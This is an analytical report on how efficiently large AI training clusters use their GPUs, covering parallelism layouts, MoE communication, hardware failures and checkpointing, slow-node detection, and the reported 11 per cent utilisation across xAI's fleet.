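Tensor parallelism slows training because the GPUs have to combine partial results four times in every layer and can't continue until they have finished. In Meta's experiments on about 2,000 GPUs, splitting matrices across four GPUs instead of eight made training about 10 per cent faster, but each GPU had to hold twice as much of the model.

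*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) shows a similar effect for the 30-billion-parameter Llama. The best layout split matrices across two GPUs and reached an MFU of 49.2 per cent. Splitting them across four, with everything else unchanged, lowered it to 42.5 per cent. The wider split adds communication and gives each GPU narrower matrices, which need more memory traffic for the same amount of arithmetic.

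Splitting the batch into larger portions helps MFU when the matrices are narrow. In the four-way layout, passing four texts through the pipeline at a time instead of one raised MFU from 42.5 to 44.6 per cent. In the two-way layout, passing two texts instead of one lowered it from 49.2 to 46.0 per cent. Larger portions leave fewer of them to fill the pipeline, and the extra idle time probably outweighed the gain.

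### Waiting for memory

Operations limited by memory, such as normalisation, can take up a noticeable part of each step. In the 2023 tests, a faster program for normalisation raised MFU from 45.2 to 49.2 per cent.

Such a program can also slow down the network. Reflection found that its normalisation program occupied so many of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors that too few were left for communication. Replacing the program shortened each training step by 10 per cent.

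MoE models lose more time this way than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplication takes about 70 per cent of the running time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. An MoE model divides its arithmetic into many small multiplications, one set for each expert. The GPU must also sort the tokens by expert before these multiplications, and this routing adds about 9 per cent to the time for a layer even after optimisation.

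### The all-to-all traffic of MoE models

Engineers call the movement of tokens to and from their experts an all-to-all exchange, because any GPU may have to send tokens to any other. NVIDIA estimates that this exchange can take up to 60 per cent of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3 without optimisation.

Most of this loss is avoidable. The software can compute on one portion of the batch while the tokens of another are travelling. NVIDIA improved this technique for a round of benchmarks in June 2026 and reports that it overlapped nearly all of the exchange with computation during steady operation. DeepSeek-V3 trained 8 per cent faster as a result. Balancing the pipeline stages brought another 4 per cent, and a faster router and token exchange brought 5 per cent.

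MoE training can also leave a GPU waiting for the server's CPU, which has to launch many small programs on it. NVIDIA's engineers merged some of these programs and recorded the whole training step in advance so that the GPU could run it without further instructions. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, these changes made training more than 8 per cent faster for DeepSeek-V3 and 93 per cent faster for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller MoE model.

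### Why Beam reached only 21 per cent

Beam is an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token. Each GB300 that trained it did about 473 TFLOP/s of useful work, compared with 400 TFLOP/s for each H100 in Meta's larger cluster. Beam's MFU was still lower, at 21 per cent, because the GB300's peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s is more than twice the H100's.

Reflection's GPUs were faster at arithmetic than Meta's H100s, but each had 400 gigabits per second of bandwidth between racks, the same as each H100 had between servers. In the time it takes to receive one byte at that rate, an H100 can perform about 20,000 operations and one of Reflection's GPUs can perform 45,000. Reflection reduced the load on the network between racks by keeping the attention and expert traffic inside the racks, on NVLink.

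NVIDIA's record of 1,648 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 on the same type of GPU is 3.5 times Beam's speed. The number format explains a factor of two at most, because NVIDIA very likely used FP8 and Reflection mainly used BF16. The remaining factor of at least 1.7 could come from several differences. NVIDIA used only 256 GPUs, and DeepSeek-V3 does more arithmetic per token. Reflection also kept some of Beam's intermediate results in a 32-bit format for accuracy, which increases memory traffic. Reflection doesn't say how much each difference contributed, so it's unclear how much of the gap better software could close.

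The average MFU of 18 per cent is lower than the steady 21 per cent because training was slow after each restart. It typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90 per cent of the normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95 per cent.

The 18 per cent figure excludes the time when no training steps were running. Training Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs (6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion). At their BF16 peak, the 6,144 GPUs could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in the 21.9 days of the run. The MFU over the whole period was therefore about 13 per cent, and interruptions account for most of the difference from 18 per cent.

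### Benchmarks compared with real runs

Benchmarks of Llama 3 405B give a higher MFU than Meta achieved, which was at most 43 per cent. Patel and Nishball report about 54 per cent in BF16 on 576 to 2,304 H100s, with almost no change as the cluster grew. The benchmarks used NVIDIA's own cluster and scripts, and Patel and Nishball treat the results as reference values that cloud companies should try to match.

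Part of the gap is due to newer software. The same article follows a benchmark of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 128 H100s. Its BF16 MFU rose from 34 per cent in January 2024 to 54 per cent in December. NVIDIA's engineers had written faster programs for matrix multiplication and communication. In FP8, MFU rose from 29.5 to 39.5 per cent over the same period. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B before most of that year's improvements were available.

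Another part is due to how FLOPs are counted. NVIDIA's benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use a figure of 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for a text of 8,192 tokens, or about 2,650 billion per token. That matches the formula with all of the attention computation included, even the half that good software skips. If SemiAnalysis used the same count, including only the necessary half of the attention computation would lower its 54 per cent to about 52 per cent.

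The benchmark also avoids Meta's problem with small batches because it uses weak scaling, in which the batch grows with the cluster so that each copy of the model always has the same amount of work. Meta used strong scaling. It kept its total batch at 16 million tokens when it doubled its cluster, so each copy had less work. The benchmark's nearly constant 54 per cent therefore doesn't show how utilisation would change if a developer added GPUs without enlarging the batch.

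### Scaling to 8,192 GPUs in MLPerf

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. Version 6.0, published in June 2026, added a DeepSeek-V3 test, and the largest entries used 8,192 GPUs.

In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave describes its scaling from 2,048 to 8,192 GB300s as "near-linear". The table compares CoreWeave's times with those that Wccftech lists for GB200s. Scaling efficiency is the speedup divided by the ratio of GPU counts, both relative to the smallest cluster listed for each chip.

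| Chip | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes used | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 | 100% |
| GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 | 90% |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 | 69% |
| GB200 | 4,096 | 4.38 | 18,000 | 100% |
| GB200 | 8,192 | 3.34 | 27,400 | 66% |

With four times as many GPUs, CoreWeave finished training 2.7 times as fast and used 46 per cent more GPU time, so "near-linear" is a generous description. Most of the loss in efficiency came in the second doubling, which made training only 1.5 times as fast. CoreWeave used MXFP8 for all three entries, so a change of number format can't explain the loss.

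MFU may have fallen by less than a third in these tests, because a team that enlarges the batch for a bigger cluster may need more tokens to reach the same quality, which lengthens the test even if the chips are just as busy. If the team keeps the batch fixed, as Meta did, each GPU has less work. Short delays also take up a larger share of a two-minute test than of a run that lasts weeks. NVIDIA measured only the speed per GPU in its own DeepSeek-V3 test and found almost no loss between 256 and 1,024 GB300s.

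Microsoft Azure had the fastest Llama 3.1 405B entry, reaching the target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. Although this cluster is large for a public benchmark, it is small for a frontier developer. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 13 times as many GPUs, and MLPerf results don't show how well training scales to that size.

### What developers leave unpublished

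Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish MFU figures, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models and hardware benchmarks. The closed developers may reach higher utilisation, since they have large engineering teams and a strong financial reason to tune their software. But they also train on larger clusters, where high utilisation is harder to achieve.

Utilisation figures for the later stages of training are scarce, even for open models. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for Beam's reinforcement learning, more than for its main training, but gives no MFU for that stage. Between 80 and 84 per cent of those GPUs were generating the model's attempts at tasks, so an MFU for the rest would cover at most a fifth of the hardware.

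## How much time do failures and slow machines cost?

The best-documented large training runs lost about 3 to 10 per cent of their time to failures. This share grows with cluster size unless operators also recover faster. Slow machines can waste even more time, because they delay every step and often produce no error message.

### What happens when a GPU fails

In a synchronous run, one failed GPU leaves all the others waiting for data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mycroft* that such a stall can spread through a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds.

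The usual remedy is to stop the run and restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and of the running averages used to update them. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe how this works at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok:

1. The operators or their software notice the failure. This takes about a minute if a machine reports an error. If the run just hangs, the logs may show nothing until a timer runs out, which can take an hour.
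2. They look for the faulty machine, which takes 2 to 15 minutes if there is a clear error. One hang took ByteDance's engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose. A GPU that occasionally made arithmetic errors took more than eight hours of testing.
3. They replace the machine with a spare and start the software again.
4. The machines load the last checkpoint, often several terabytes of data.
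5. The run repeats the steps it had completed since that checkpoint.

The last three stages often take more than ten minutes on a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs.

Hangs are hard to diagnose because every machine looks equally stuck. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which one GPU became defective and all the others stopped almost at once, without any error message. The run timed out ten minutes later, and nothing in the logs showed which machine was faulty. Engineers could reproduce the fault only after training a small model on several machines for more than six hours.

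### The interruptions of Llama 3.1 405B

During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. The table groups the causes given in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
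| Other GPU faults, including 6 cases of silent arithmetic errors | 48 | 11% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 2% |

Meta's paper gives the first row's share as 30.1 per cent, but 148 of 419 is 35.3 per cent. With that correction, GPU faults of all kinds caused 64 per cent of the unexpected interruptions, not 58.7 per cent as the paper states. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's record for an interval of 2.78 hours between hardware failures, but that is the interval between all 466 interruptions, including those for planned maintenance and software bugs.

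Meta reports an effective training time of more than 90 per cent, so it lost less than 130 of the 1,296 hours. That is at most 17 minutes per interruption on average, including time spent repeating training steps. Recovery was fast because it was mostly automatic, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

### What this implies for 100,000 GPUs

Meta's 16,384 GPUs ran for 1,296 hours, or 21.2 million GPU-hours, which is about 50,700 GPU-hours per unexpected interruption. A single GPU would reach that total only after almost six years. In a larger cluster with the same failure rate per GPU:

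time between interruptions = 50,700 GPU-hours ÷ number of GPUs

A run on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes. With 220,000, roughly the number at Colossus 1, it would fail every 14 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate for 100,000 GPUs that is also about 30 minutes.

Other runs have had very different failure rates, so the projection could be far off. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for recovering from interruptions, cites a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Lablup, a Korean software company, measured 56.2 hours in a run on 480 GPUs of a 504-GPU cluster. The ByteDance rows below give the length of each of two runs divided by the number of incidents resolved, excluding restarts for planned code changes.

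| Run | GPUs | Hours between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Interval if scaled to 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 | 8,100 | 5 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster | 480 | 56.2 | 27,000 | 16 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| ByteDance, MoE model | 9,600 | 7.7 | 74,000 | 44 minutes |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 13.9 | 134,000 | 80 minutes |

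Part of this range comes from different definitions of a failure, but the rates themselves also vary. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, notes that a new cluster is more likely to contain faulty GPUs. ByteDance saw more failures late in its runs, which it blames partly on long continuous use. Some failures also have little to do with the number of GPUs. For example, a software bug won't necessarily stop a run on 100,000 GPUs six times as often as a run on 16,384.

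The Llama figure also comes from H100s in eight-GPU servers, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the newer 72-GPU racks at Colossus 2 are. Their reliability could be higher or lower.

### How often to save a checkpoint

If a run saves rarely, it has to repeat many steps after each failure. If it saves often, the saving itself takes time. Suppose each save pauses training for δ seconds, the run saves every T seconds, and it fails every M seconds on average. Saving then takes up δ/T of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 seconds of work, which is T/2M of the time. Together:

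lost fraction = δ ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives a formula that John Young published in 1974:

T = √(2δM)

At Meta's failure rate, M is about 11,100 seconds, so the best interval for a 30-second pause is √(2 × 30 × 11,100), or about 816 seconds.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost to saving and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
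| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 13.6 minutes | 7% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 18% |
| 220,000 | 14 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 27% |

These losses don't include the time spent finding the fault and restarting. If a failure occurred after every 30 minutes of training and each took ten minutes to fix, the GPUs would also be idle for a quarter of the time.

Lablup applied the formula to a real run. In the main phase, a save paused training for about 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes, which by the formula lost 2.2 per cent of the time instead of 1.3. In a later phase the interval was 40 per cent longer than the best value, but this added only 0.1 percentage points to the loss. The exact interval therefore matters little on a small cluster where failures are days apart, but much more at 100,000 GPUs, where most failures would come before the next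 save if saves were 134 minutes apart.

Larger clusters need shorter pauses to save checkpoints. ByteDance copies each GPU's part of the checkpoint into the server's ordinary memory and sends a second copy to another server when the network is idle. Training continues during most of this process. In a test with 16,384 of NVIDIA's L20 GPUs, a save paused training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a standard method that stops training until the save is complete. ByteDance could therefore save after every step and lose less than 0.9 per cent of training speed. A failure then destroys about one step of work, and most of the remaining lost time is spent diagnosing the fault and restarting.

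### How ByteDance reached 97 per cent

Wan and colleagues report an effective training time of up to 97 per cent for two production runs on 9,600 Hopper GPUs. One run trained a dense model with over 70 billion parameters for three months, and the other trained an MoE model with over 200 billion parameters for one month. Later in both runs, the share fell slightly when a new feature for long texts caused several failures. It was also lower for the MoE model, whose custom code needed more restarts.

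ByteDance saves time by replacing suspect machines without first diagnosing the exact fault. When a run hangs, its software compares what the program is doing on every machine. Most machines are at the same point in the program, and those that aren't usually belong to one group, such as the stages of one pipeline. ByteDance replaces the whole group. This can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but it wastes less than leaving 9,600 GPUs idle.

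ByteDance keeps replacement machines that are already running the software and have passed their checks. It keeps enough to cover 99 per cent of the cases its failure model predicts, which means four for a job on 1,024 machines.

Many interruptions are deliberate. Code and data changes accounted for 17 per cent of the incidents that ByteDance recorded across all its language-model training in three months. Its engineers now hold changes that aren't urgent until the next failure, or for at most about a day, so that one restart serves both purposes. They also install new code without rebuilding the software on each machine, which shortened a restart on 16,384 GPUs from 768 to 65 seconds.

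Silent data corruption, in which a GPU gives wrong answers without reporting an error, remains slow to diagnose. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only 70 per cent of these cases at ByteDance. If simpler checks don't find the fault, ByteDance's engineers arrange the machines in a grid and rerun a smaller version of the job on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is where the failing row and the failing column cross. Incidents with invalid numbers in the training results, a common sign of this problem, took 71 minutes to resolve on average, compared with about a minute and a half for ordinary GPU program errors.

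ByteDance reported the 97 per cent figure for its own system, and it would be hard to match on a much larger cluster. At the same incident rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have incidents about ten times as often. If each took just as long to resolve, the lost time would rise from 3 to about 31 per cent.

Reflection did worse at a smaller scale, losing perhaps a quarter of the time on its 6,144 GB300s. This estimate is based on the gap between Beam's MFU over the whole run and its higher MFU while executing steps.

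### A close look at 504 GPUs

Lablup had more detailed data on a smaller cluster, where the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, an MoE model with 102 billion parameters, in late 2025. The cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares, each with eight B200s. Lablup analysed 55 days of monitoring data and 73 days of logs.

In the 23 training sessions that ended abnormally, the run lost an average of 59 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint. Loading the checkpoint and the training data then took a median of 31 minutes, so each failure set the run back by about an hour and a half. That delay is tolerable when failures are 56 hours apart, but a cluster that failed every 30 minutes would never make progress.

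A faster network probably wouldn't have shortened the loading much, because the servers used only 21.5 per cent of the storage system's maximum reading speed. They spent much of the time waiting for their requests to go through. A worse bottleneck had appeared when the team first used all 60 servers, which overwhelmed the storage system with small, scattered requests. Starting a run took more than eight hours. Reorganising the data and changing the storage settings cut this to less than eight minutes. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

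Automatic restarts were no more successful per attempt than manual ones. Lablup reports a success rate 2.7 times as high for automatic restarts, but it counts a whole series of them as one try. By that count, 4 of 12 series got the run going again, compared with 13 of 104 manual starts. The 12 series contained 73 attempts, and one series was 30 failures in a row. The advantage of automatic restarts is that they also work at night and at weekends. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, although the first figure is based on only four cases.

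Lablup also tried to predict failures. It examined 751 measurements for ten GPU failures, but no single measurement was a consistent sign of failure across different failure types.

Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a training session. Operators had mostly excluded them on purpose because of worries about their performance. At least two had repeatedly slowed training without failing outright.

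### Machines that run slowly

Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, call such machines "grey nodes". At Amazon, they found several causes:

- Some GPUs overheat. In one server, a GPU at 50 °C ran at 1.93 GHz and another at 77 °C ran at 1.38 GHz, or 28 per cent slower.
- When a GPU's network card fails, the communication software sends its data through another GPU's card. The run continues, but that card now has twice the traffic. Fixing one such fault shortened each step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds.
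- A weak power supply can slow a GPU down even when its reported clock speed and utilisation look normal.
- Poor settings for the server's CPUs can cut training speed by up to 15 per cent.

If 10,000 GPUs in a synchronous run all had to wait for the one at 77 °C, and arithmetic took up the whole step, the slowdown would be the same as from switching off 2,800 of them. Real losses are usually smaller because GPUs spend part of each step communicating or waiting. Losses also depend on where the fault is. Karfakis and colleagues point out that a weak network link can stall a pipeline in one layout and hardly matter in another.

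Standard tests miss many of these machines because the tests are short and mainly check whether the hardware works. Amazon's system, Guard, compares each server with others in the same training job. If a server slows the run by about 10 per cent, Guard waits until the next checkpoint to act, but if the slowdown is 20 per cent or more, it immediately restarts the run with a replacement. The suspect server must pass a one- to two-hour test, which includes exchanging data with another server, before it can return.

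The table shows the results as Amazon added more checks to a training effort on thousands of GPUs.

| Checks in use | MFU | Mean hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | 5% | 6.6 |
| Plus longer tests outside training | 10% | 8.1 |
| Plus monitoring during training | 14% | 9.2 |
| Plus improved tests outside training | 17% | 16.7 |

The average training step also fell from 17 to 10 seconds. These are large gains, but they come from production work over several months, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether the model or the training software changed in that time. The starting point was also very low, so a better-maintained cluster would have less to gain.

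Guard's first check wrongly flags 12.4 per cent of healthy servers and misses 7.8 per cent of slow ones. In a hypothetical cluster of 1,000 servers with ten slow ones, it would flag about nine slow servers and 123 healthy ones, so the second test is essential.

Slow machines seem to be common elsewhere too. Lablup cites a study in which they affected 59 per cent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, with an average delay of 35 per cent. Another study it cites found that stragglers wasted 10.4 per cent of GPU time, mostly because of uneven work and pauses in the software, which replacing hardware would not fix.

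Unlike an older chip that is slower by design, a faulty slow machine runs below its own specification, often unpredictably, and operators can repair or replace it. Engineers know the older chip's speed in advance, so they can plan for it by giving it less work.

### Finding the machine that delays the rest

Mycroft, which ByteDance has used since October 2024, finds stuck and slow machines by tracking the data they exchange. For each GPU, it counts how many pieces of data the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many have arrived. If the GPU has prepared more than the card has sent, the network is the likely problem. If all three counts are equal but have stopped rising, the GPU itself may be at fault.

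Because a stall spreads quickly, Mycroft can detect a problem by monitoring at most ten GPUs. It then searches the affected group for the GPU that has made the least progress, or one that keeps starting or finishing late.

In production, Mycroft detected problems within 15 seconds in 90 per cent of cases and identified the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60 per cent. Deng and colleagues deliberately caused seven kinds of fault, such as a disabled network card and a GPU with limited power. Mycroft identified the cause within 13 seconds each time, but this test used only 32 A100s.

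Mycroft is better at detecting hangs and severe slowdowns than mild ones. With its usual settings, it reacts when data transfer falls to half its normal speed or when the time between exchanges doubles. A server that makes every step 10 per cent longer could go unnoticed, although a three-month run slowed this way would lose about the same share of its time as Meta's run lost to all its interruptions.

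## How busy is a whole fleet, and what does xAI's 11 per cent mean?

In the spring of 2026, an internal memo put the MFU of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs at about 11 per cent. Chips can work all day and still reach only a small fraction of their peak, so the figure does not mean that 89 per cent of the GPUs were idle, as many readers concluded. A fleet's average MFU is also normally well below that of the developer's largest training run, because it includes small experiments, failed jobs and reinforcement learning.

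### The memo and what followed

Michael Nicolls, xAI's president, wrote the memo, and Business Insider first reported it. The Information, a technology news site, then confirmed the figure through a person who had seen the data and said that MFU had been around 11 per cent "in recent weeks". *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), from a personal news digest, summarised the article on 1 May, so those weeks were probably in March or April.

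A researcher at a rival developer told The Information that 11 per cent was "appallingly low", although most of xAI's competitors also found it hard to get above 40 per cent. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* reports that xAI wants to reach 50 per cent, but gives no date for this target.

xAI doesn't seem to have published a newer MFU figure. The closest thing to a reply came in May, when Musk announced that SpaceX had nearly finished its own training software, written mostly in the programming language C, for a cluster of 220,000 GB300s. According to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026), he said it could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, Google's machine-learning framework, on very large training jobs. xAI would use it to train Grok 5.

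A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with the memo, because ten times 11 per cent is 110 per cent of peak. That is possible only if the new software uses a smaller number format than the one used to calculate the peak, as in NVIDIA's FP4 run that reached 137 per cent of the BF16 peak. Otherwise, either the JAX software ran well below 11 per cent on the jobs Musk had in mind, or he was exaggerating.

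One other report on xAI's old JAX software, gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, cites a SemiAnalysis post that put the software's MFU below 10 per cent. This is consistent with the memo, but the article is an AI-generated summary of a social media post, so it adds little.

The 11 per cent figure also no longer describes the fleet. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, gives a planned total of 1.44 million GPUs, which implies that the company already had about 780,000 in September.

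### What the average might cover

The number format behind xAI's 11 per cent isn't publicly known, and the figure's meaning depends heavily on it. The table shows how fast each GPU would have to run to reach 11 per cent of different dense peaks.

| Chip and peak | Speed at 11% MFU (TFLOP/s) | Speed in a published run (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 109 | 400 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| H100, FP8 | 218 | 400 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
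| GB300, BF16 | 275 | 473 (Beam) |
| GB300, FP8 | 550 | 473 (Beam) |
| GB300, FP4 | 1,650 | 1,648 (NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 record) |

If xAI calculated its 11 per cent against the FP8 peak, its GB300s did useful arithmetic faster than Reflection's did when training Beam, and the result would be unremarkable. If it used the BF16 peak, its GB300s were only 58 per cent as fast as Reflection's. xAI is very unlikely to have used the FP4 peak, because its whole fleet would then have had to match a vendor's record.

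The 50 per cent target is weak evidence that xAI used BF16. Half the BF16 peak of a GB300 is 1,250 TFLOP/s, which is ambitious but below NVIDIA's record for DeepSeek-V3. Half the FP8 peak is 2,500 TFLOP/s, about 1.5 times that record. NVIDIA has exceeded 50 per cent in FP8, but only with a dense model, Llama 3.1 405B.

The average also depends on how xAI weighted its different chips. In early April 2026, it had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 250,000 Blackwell GPUs running. If the older chips had an MFU of 20 per cent and the Blackwells 8 per cent, the average would be 13 per cent with each GPU counted equally. Weighting each GPU by its peak speed would lower the average to 11 per cent, because the Blackwells provide three quarters of the fleet's rated computing power.

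It is also unclear which jobs xAI included. The figure could cover its main training run, all training jobs while they were running, or every GPU it had, including idle ones and those answering users' questions. The Information presents it as a figure for the 500,000 GPUs, but the article may have reported two separate facts together.

The timing could also have lowered the average. xAI's first 110,000 GB300s were running by early April, so the "recent weeks" may have included time when engineers were still testing a new cluster. Faults and slow restarts are common at that stage.

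### Why 60,000 GPUs is the wrong number

Mujtaba multiplies 550,000 GPUs by 11 per cent and writes that xAI is using the equivalent of about 60,000. But 60,000 GPUs would have to run at 100 per cent of their rated peak to do that much work, and power limits alone make that unrealistic.

A fairer comparison is with GPUs running at the 40 per cent that good training runs achieve:

500,000 × 11 ÷ 40 = 137,500 GPUs

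If the 11 per cent covers all 500,000 of xAI's GPUs, a developer with 137,500 GPUs of the same mix and an MFU of 40 per cent could therefore do as much useful arithmetic. Even so, all 500,000 may have been running. All 16,384 of Meta's GPUs were running when it trained Llama 3.1 405B at an MFU of 41 per cent, although the reasoning behind the 60,000 figure would imply that about 9,700 of them were idle.

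Even at an average of 11 per cent of their BF16 peak, the 450,000 GPUs running in early April would have performed about 14 times as much useful arithmetic per second as Meta's cluster did when training Llama.

Planet Earth and Beyond's *xAI Is Dying* instead attributes the low figure to weak demand, saying so few people use Grok that its data centre is "mostly sitting idle". However, The Information describes the figure as a training problem, and training doesn't depend on how many people use the chatbot. Low demand could have reduced the average only if xAI included the GPUs that serve users in it.

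Press comparisons with other companies are also misleading. Mujtaba writes that Meta and Google get 43 and 46 per cent out of their fleets, but these figures almost certainly come from one training run each. Meta's best figure for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs is 43 per cent, and Google reported 46 per cent in 2022 for training PaLM. Neither company has published an MFU for its whole fleet. ypyl similarly gives 40 per cent as rivals' "typical" utilisation, when it is the level they struggle to exceed.

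NVIDIA's 608 H100 jobs, which averaged 25 per cent, are a better comparison because they include ordinary work as well as flagship runs. At that rate, matching xAI's output would take 220,000 GPUs. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to xAI if the 11 per cent includes idle chips, because NVIDIA's average covers only GPUs assigned to a job.

The 11 per cent could also overstate how much useful work xAI did. ypyl reports that some teams rerun completed tests to improve their usage figures. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój* says researchers do this because they fear the company will give their GPUs to another team if they look idle. The Polish article describes this as an industry habit and doesn't attribute it to xAI in particular. Repeating a test raises both the "GPU busy" reading and MFU because the chips do the arithmetic, even though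 nobody learns anything from it.

### Why a fleet scores lower than its largest run

Research teams use GPUs in bursts, because they run a batch of experiments and then stop to study the results and decide what to try next. The Information gives this as a reason for low utilisation even at the biggest developers. Other teams can use the idle GPUs, but only if they have work ready that fits them.

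GPUs also sit idle before a large job starts, because a synchronous run needs all of its chips at once. Suppose a team needs 10,000 GPUs, which become free at a steady rate over ten hours as other jobs finish. Each GPU sits idle for five hours on average, which wastes 50,000 GPU-hours in total. That is about a tenth of what a two-day experiment on 10,000 GPUs uses, but less than half a per cent of what a two-month training run uses. A fleet that runs many large experiments therefore loses much more time than one that runs a single long job. Operators can reduce the loss by running small, interruptible jobs on the idle GPUs.

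Debugging also uses GPU time. Engineers often keep their GPUs while they look for an error, because they would have to queue again if they released them. A job that fails after six hours may have had a high MFU throughout, but the team still has to repeat it.

Most experiments also use much smaller models than the final run, and small models such as Mecellem have a low MFU. A team that needs an experiment's result by tomorrow has little reason to spend a week tuning its software, but a 10 per cent speedup in a final run can save millions of dollars.

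The mix of GPU generations in xAI's Colossus 1 may also have contributed, as *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* (Tom's Hardware) suggests.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning probably lowers MFU more than any of these, because most of the GPUs spend their time generating the model's attempts at a task. To produce one token, a GPU performs about 2 FLOPs for each active parameter, and in BF16 it reads two bytes from memory to get that parameter. That is about one operation per byte, far below the H100's threshold of 295.

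The remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that the GPU uses each parameter it reads for all of them. A dense model would need about 295 simultaneous answers to keep an H100's arithmetic units fully busy. With 30, its MFU could not exceed about 10 per cent. An MoE model needs more, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. The GPU's memory limits the number of simultaneous answers, because it also has to hold intermediate results for every unfinished one.

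Answers vary in length as well. If a GPU starts 300 answers and 270 finish early, it generates the last 30 at a tenth of the efficiency. The GPUs that update the model may also have to wait for those last answers. Developers can avoid some of this delay by starting new answers before the old ones have finished, but the model may then learn from answers that an earlier version of it wrote.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an MFU of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in its main text and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. The disagreement between these assumptions shows how little data there is.

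During Beam's reinforcement learning, about 82 per cent of Reflection's GPUs were generating attempts. If those GPUs had an MFU of 5 per cent and the rest matched the 21 per cent of Beam's main training, the average across the cluster would be about 8 per cent. If Reflection counted only the arithmetic of the learning steps but still divided by all the GPUs, the figure would be less than 4 per cent.

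xAI relies heavily on this kind of training. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. If that was still a large part of its work in the spring of 2026, it could account for much of the low average. After finishing its new training software, SpaceX plans to write separate software in C for inference, partly to speed up reinforcement learning.

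### How much computing goes into final runs

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small share of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu estimated this share for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
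| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the Chinese companies come from the documents they published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu then did the following:

1. They listed the models each company released in a period that began and ended one quarter later than the spending, because a company pays for training some months before it releases the model.
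2. They took the number of FLOPs in each model's training from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range if the company had published too little.
3. They converted FLOPs into dollars: cost = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s per GPU × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.
4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values for MFU, price and any missing FLOP counts.

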